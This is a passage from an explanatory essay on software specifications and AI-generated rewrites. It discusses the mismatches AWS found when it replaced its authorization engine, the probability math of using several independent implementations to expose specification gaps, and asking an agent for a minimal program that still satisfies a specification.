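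Stored data limits how disposable code can be. An owner can delete a program and have an AI system write it again, but can't do the same with ten years of customer records. The hardest part of replacing a program is making the new one work with existing data, and a specification that covers only new input doesn't ensure that it will.

### What Amazon's specification had missed

AWS tested its specification and proved that the new authorization engine conformed to it. Trials on real requests then exposed the seven mismatches. Chakarov and colleagues attribute them all to the specification, not to the proofs or tools.

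One mismatch concerned dates and times. The team had left out milliseconds to keep the specification and proofs simple. This seemed safe, because a change to a policy can take seconds to reach all of Amazon's computers. But the old engine compared milliseconds. Suppose a policy allows access before 12:00:00.500 and a request arrives at 12:00:00.200. The old engine would allow it. Without milliseconds, both times become 12:00:00, so the request is no longer before the cutoff and the new engine would deny it.

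Other mismatches involved unusual cases of wildcard matching and the way computers represent Unicode text. Chakarov and colleagues don't give details, but one possible cause is that Java stores many emoji as two units, so two programs may disagree about whether an emoji counts as the one character that a question mark wildcard matches.

AWS's comparison exposed the mistake because the old engine didn't depend on the specification. Two engines that both conformed to it would have handled milliseconds the same way, and the mistake would have stayed hidden. A company writing something entirely new has no independent program to compare against.

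The final trial found no mismatches in 10¹⁵ requests, so any that remain are probably rare. If mismatches occurred at random, a rate above about three in 10¹⁵ would have produced at least one with 95 percent probability. At a billion requests a second, even that rate would mean only about one wrong decision every four days. But this limit applies only to requests like those in the trial, so a customer who starts using an unusual kind of policy could still discover an eighth mismatch.

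### How far several implementations help

Several implementations can expose a gap only if they fill it in different ways. Suppose the specification allows two behaviors, and each new program independently chooses the first with probability a. The chance that all n programs make the same choice, leaving the gap hidden, is

aⁿ + (1 − a)ⁿ.

If programs are equally likely to make either of two choices, the gap stays hidden 50 percent of the time with two programs, 25 percent with three and 6 percent with five. If 95 percent of programs make the same choice, it stays hidden 90 percent of the time with two programs, 77 percent with five and 36 percent with twenty. Each added program is less likely to expose the gap than the one before, which may be why most of the disagreements in Hickey's drawing program appeared with the second and third versions. Shared habits among AI models keep gaps hidden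 by making programs more likely to choose the same way. An owner who wants to find gaps should vary the models rather than just the instructions, because changing the instructions in the study by Nogueira and colleagues made almost no difference to which inputs the programs failed on.

A new implementation can reveal a gap even in an old and well-tested specification. Ron and colleagues found that the missile experiment's specification doesn't make clear how to measure certain angles. A program can compare the angle inside a corner with slightly less than 180 degrees, or the angle outside it with slightly more. These methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when the comparison has limited precision. The reference program used the first method, and programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the second. People had been using this specification for about 40 years,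 and Knight and Leveson had found no ambiguity behind the common faults in their experiment.

Adding more implementations won't reveal a mistake that the specification states clearly. Lean, for example, has independent proof checkers written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. Using several protects users from a bug in any one checker, but all of them would accept a valid proof of the compression theorem for the program that compresses nothing.

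Chlipala's story of the two bitter competitors suggests an easier way to look for gaps than writing many similar programs. An owner could ask an agent for the least useful program that still meets the specification. For the compression theorem, the agent might return the program that compresses nothing, and anyone who tried it would see what was missing much sooner than if they reread the theorem. The same request would be unlikely to reveal that AWS's old engine compared milliseconds, because people have to know about a behavior of the old program before they can notice that it's missing.
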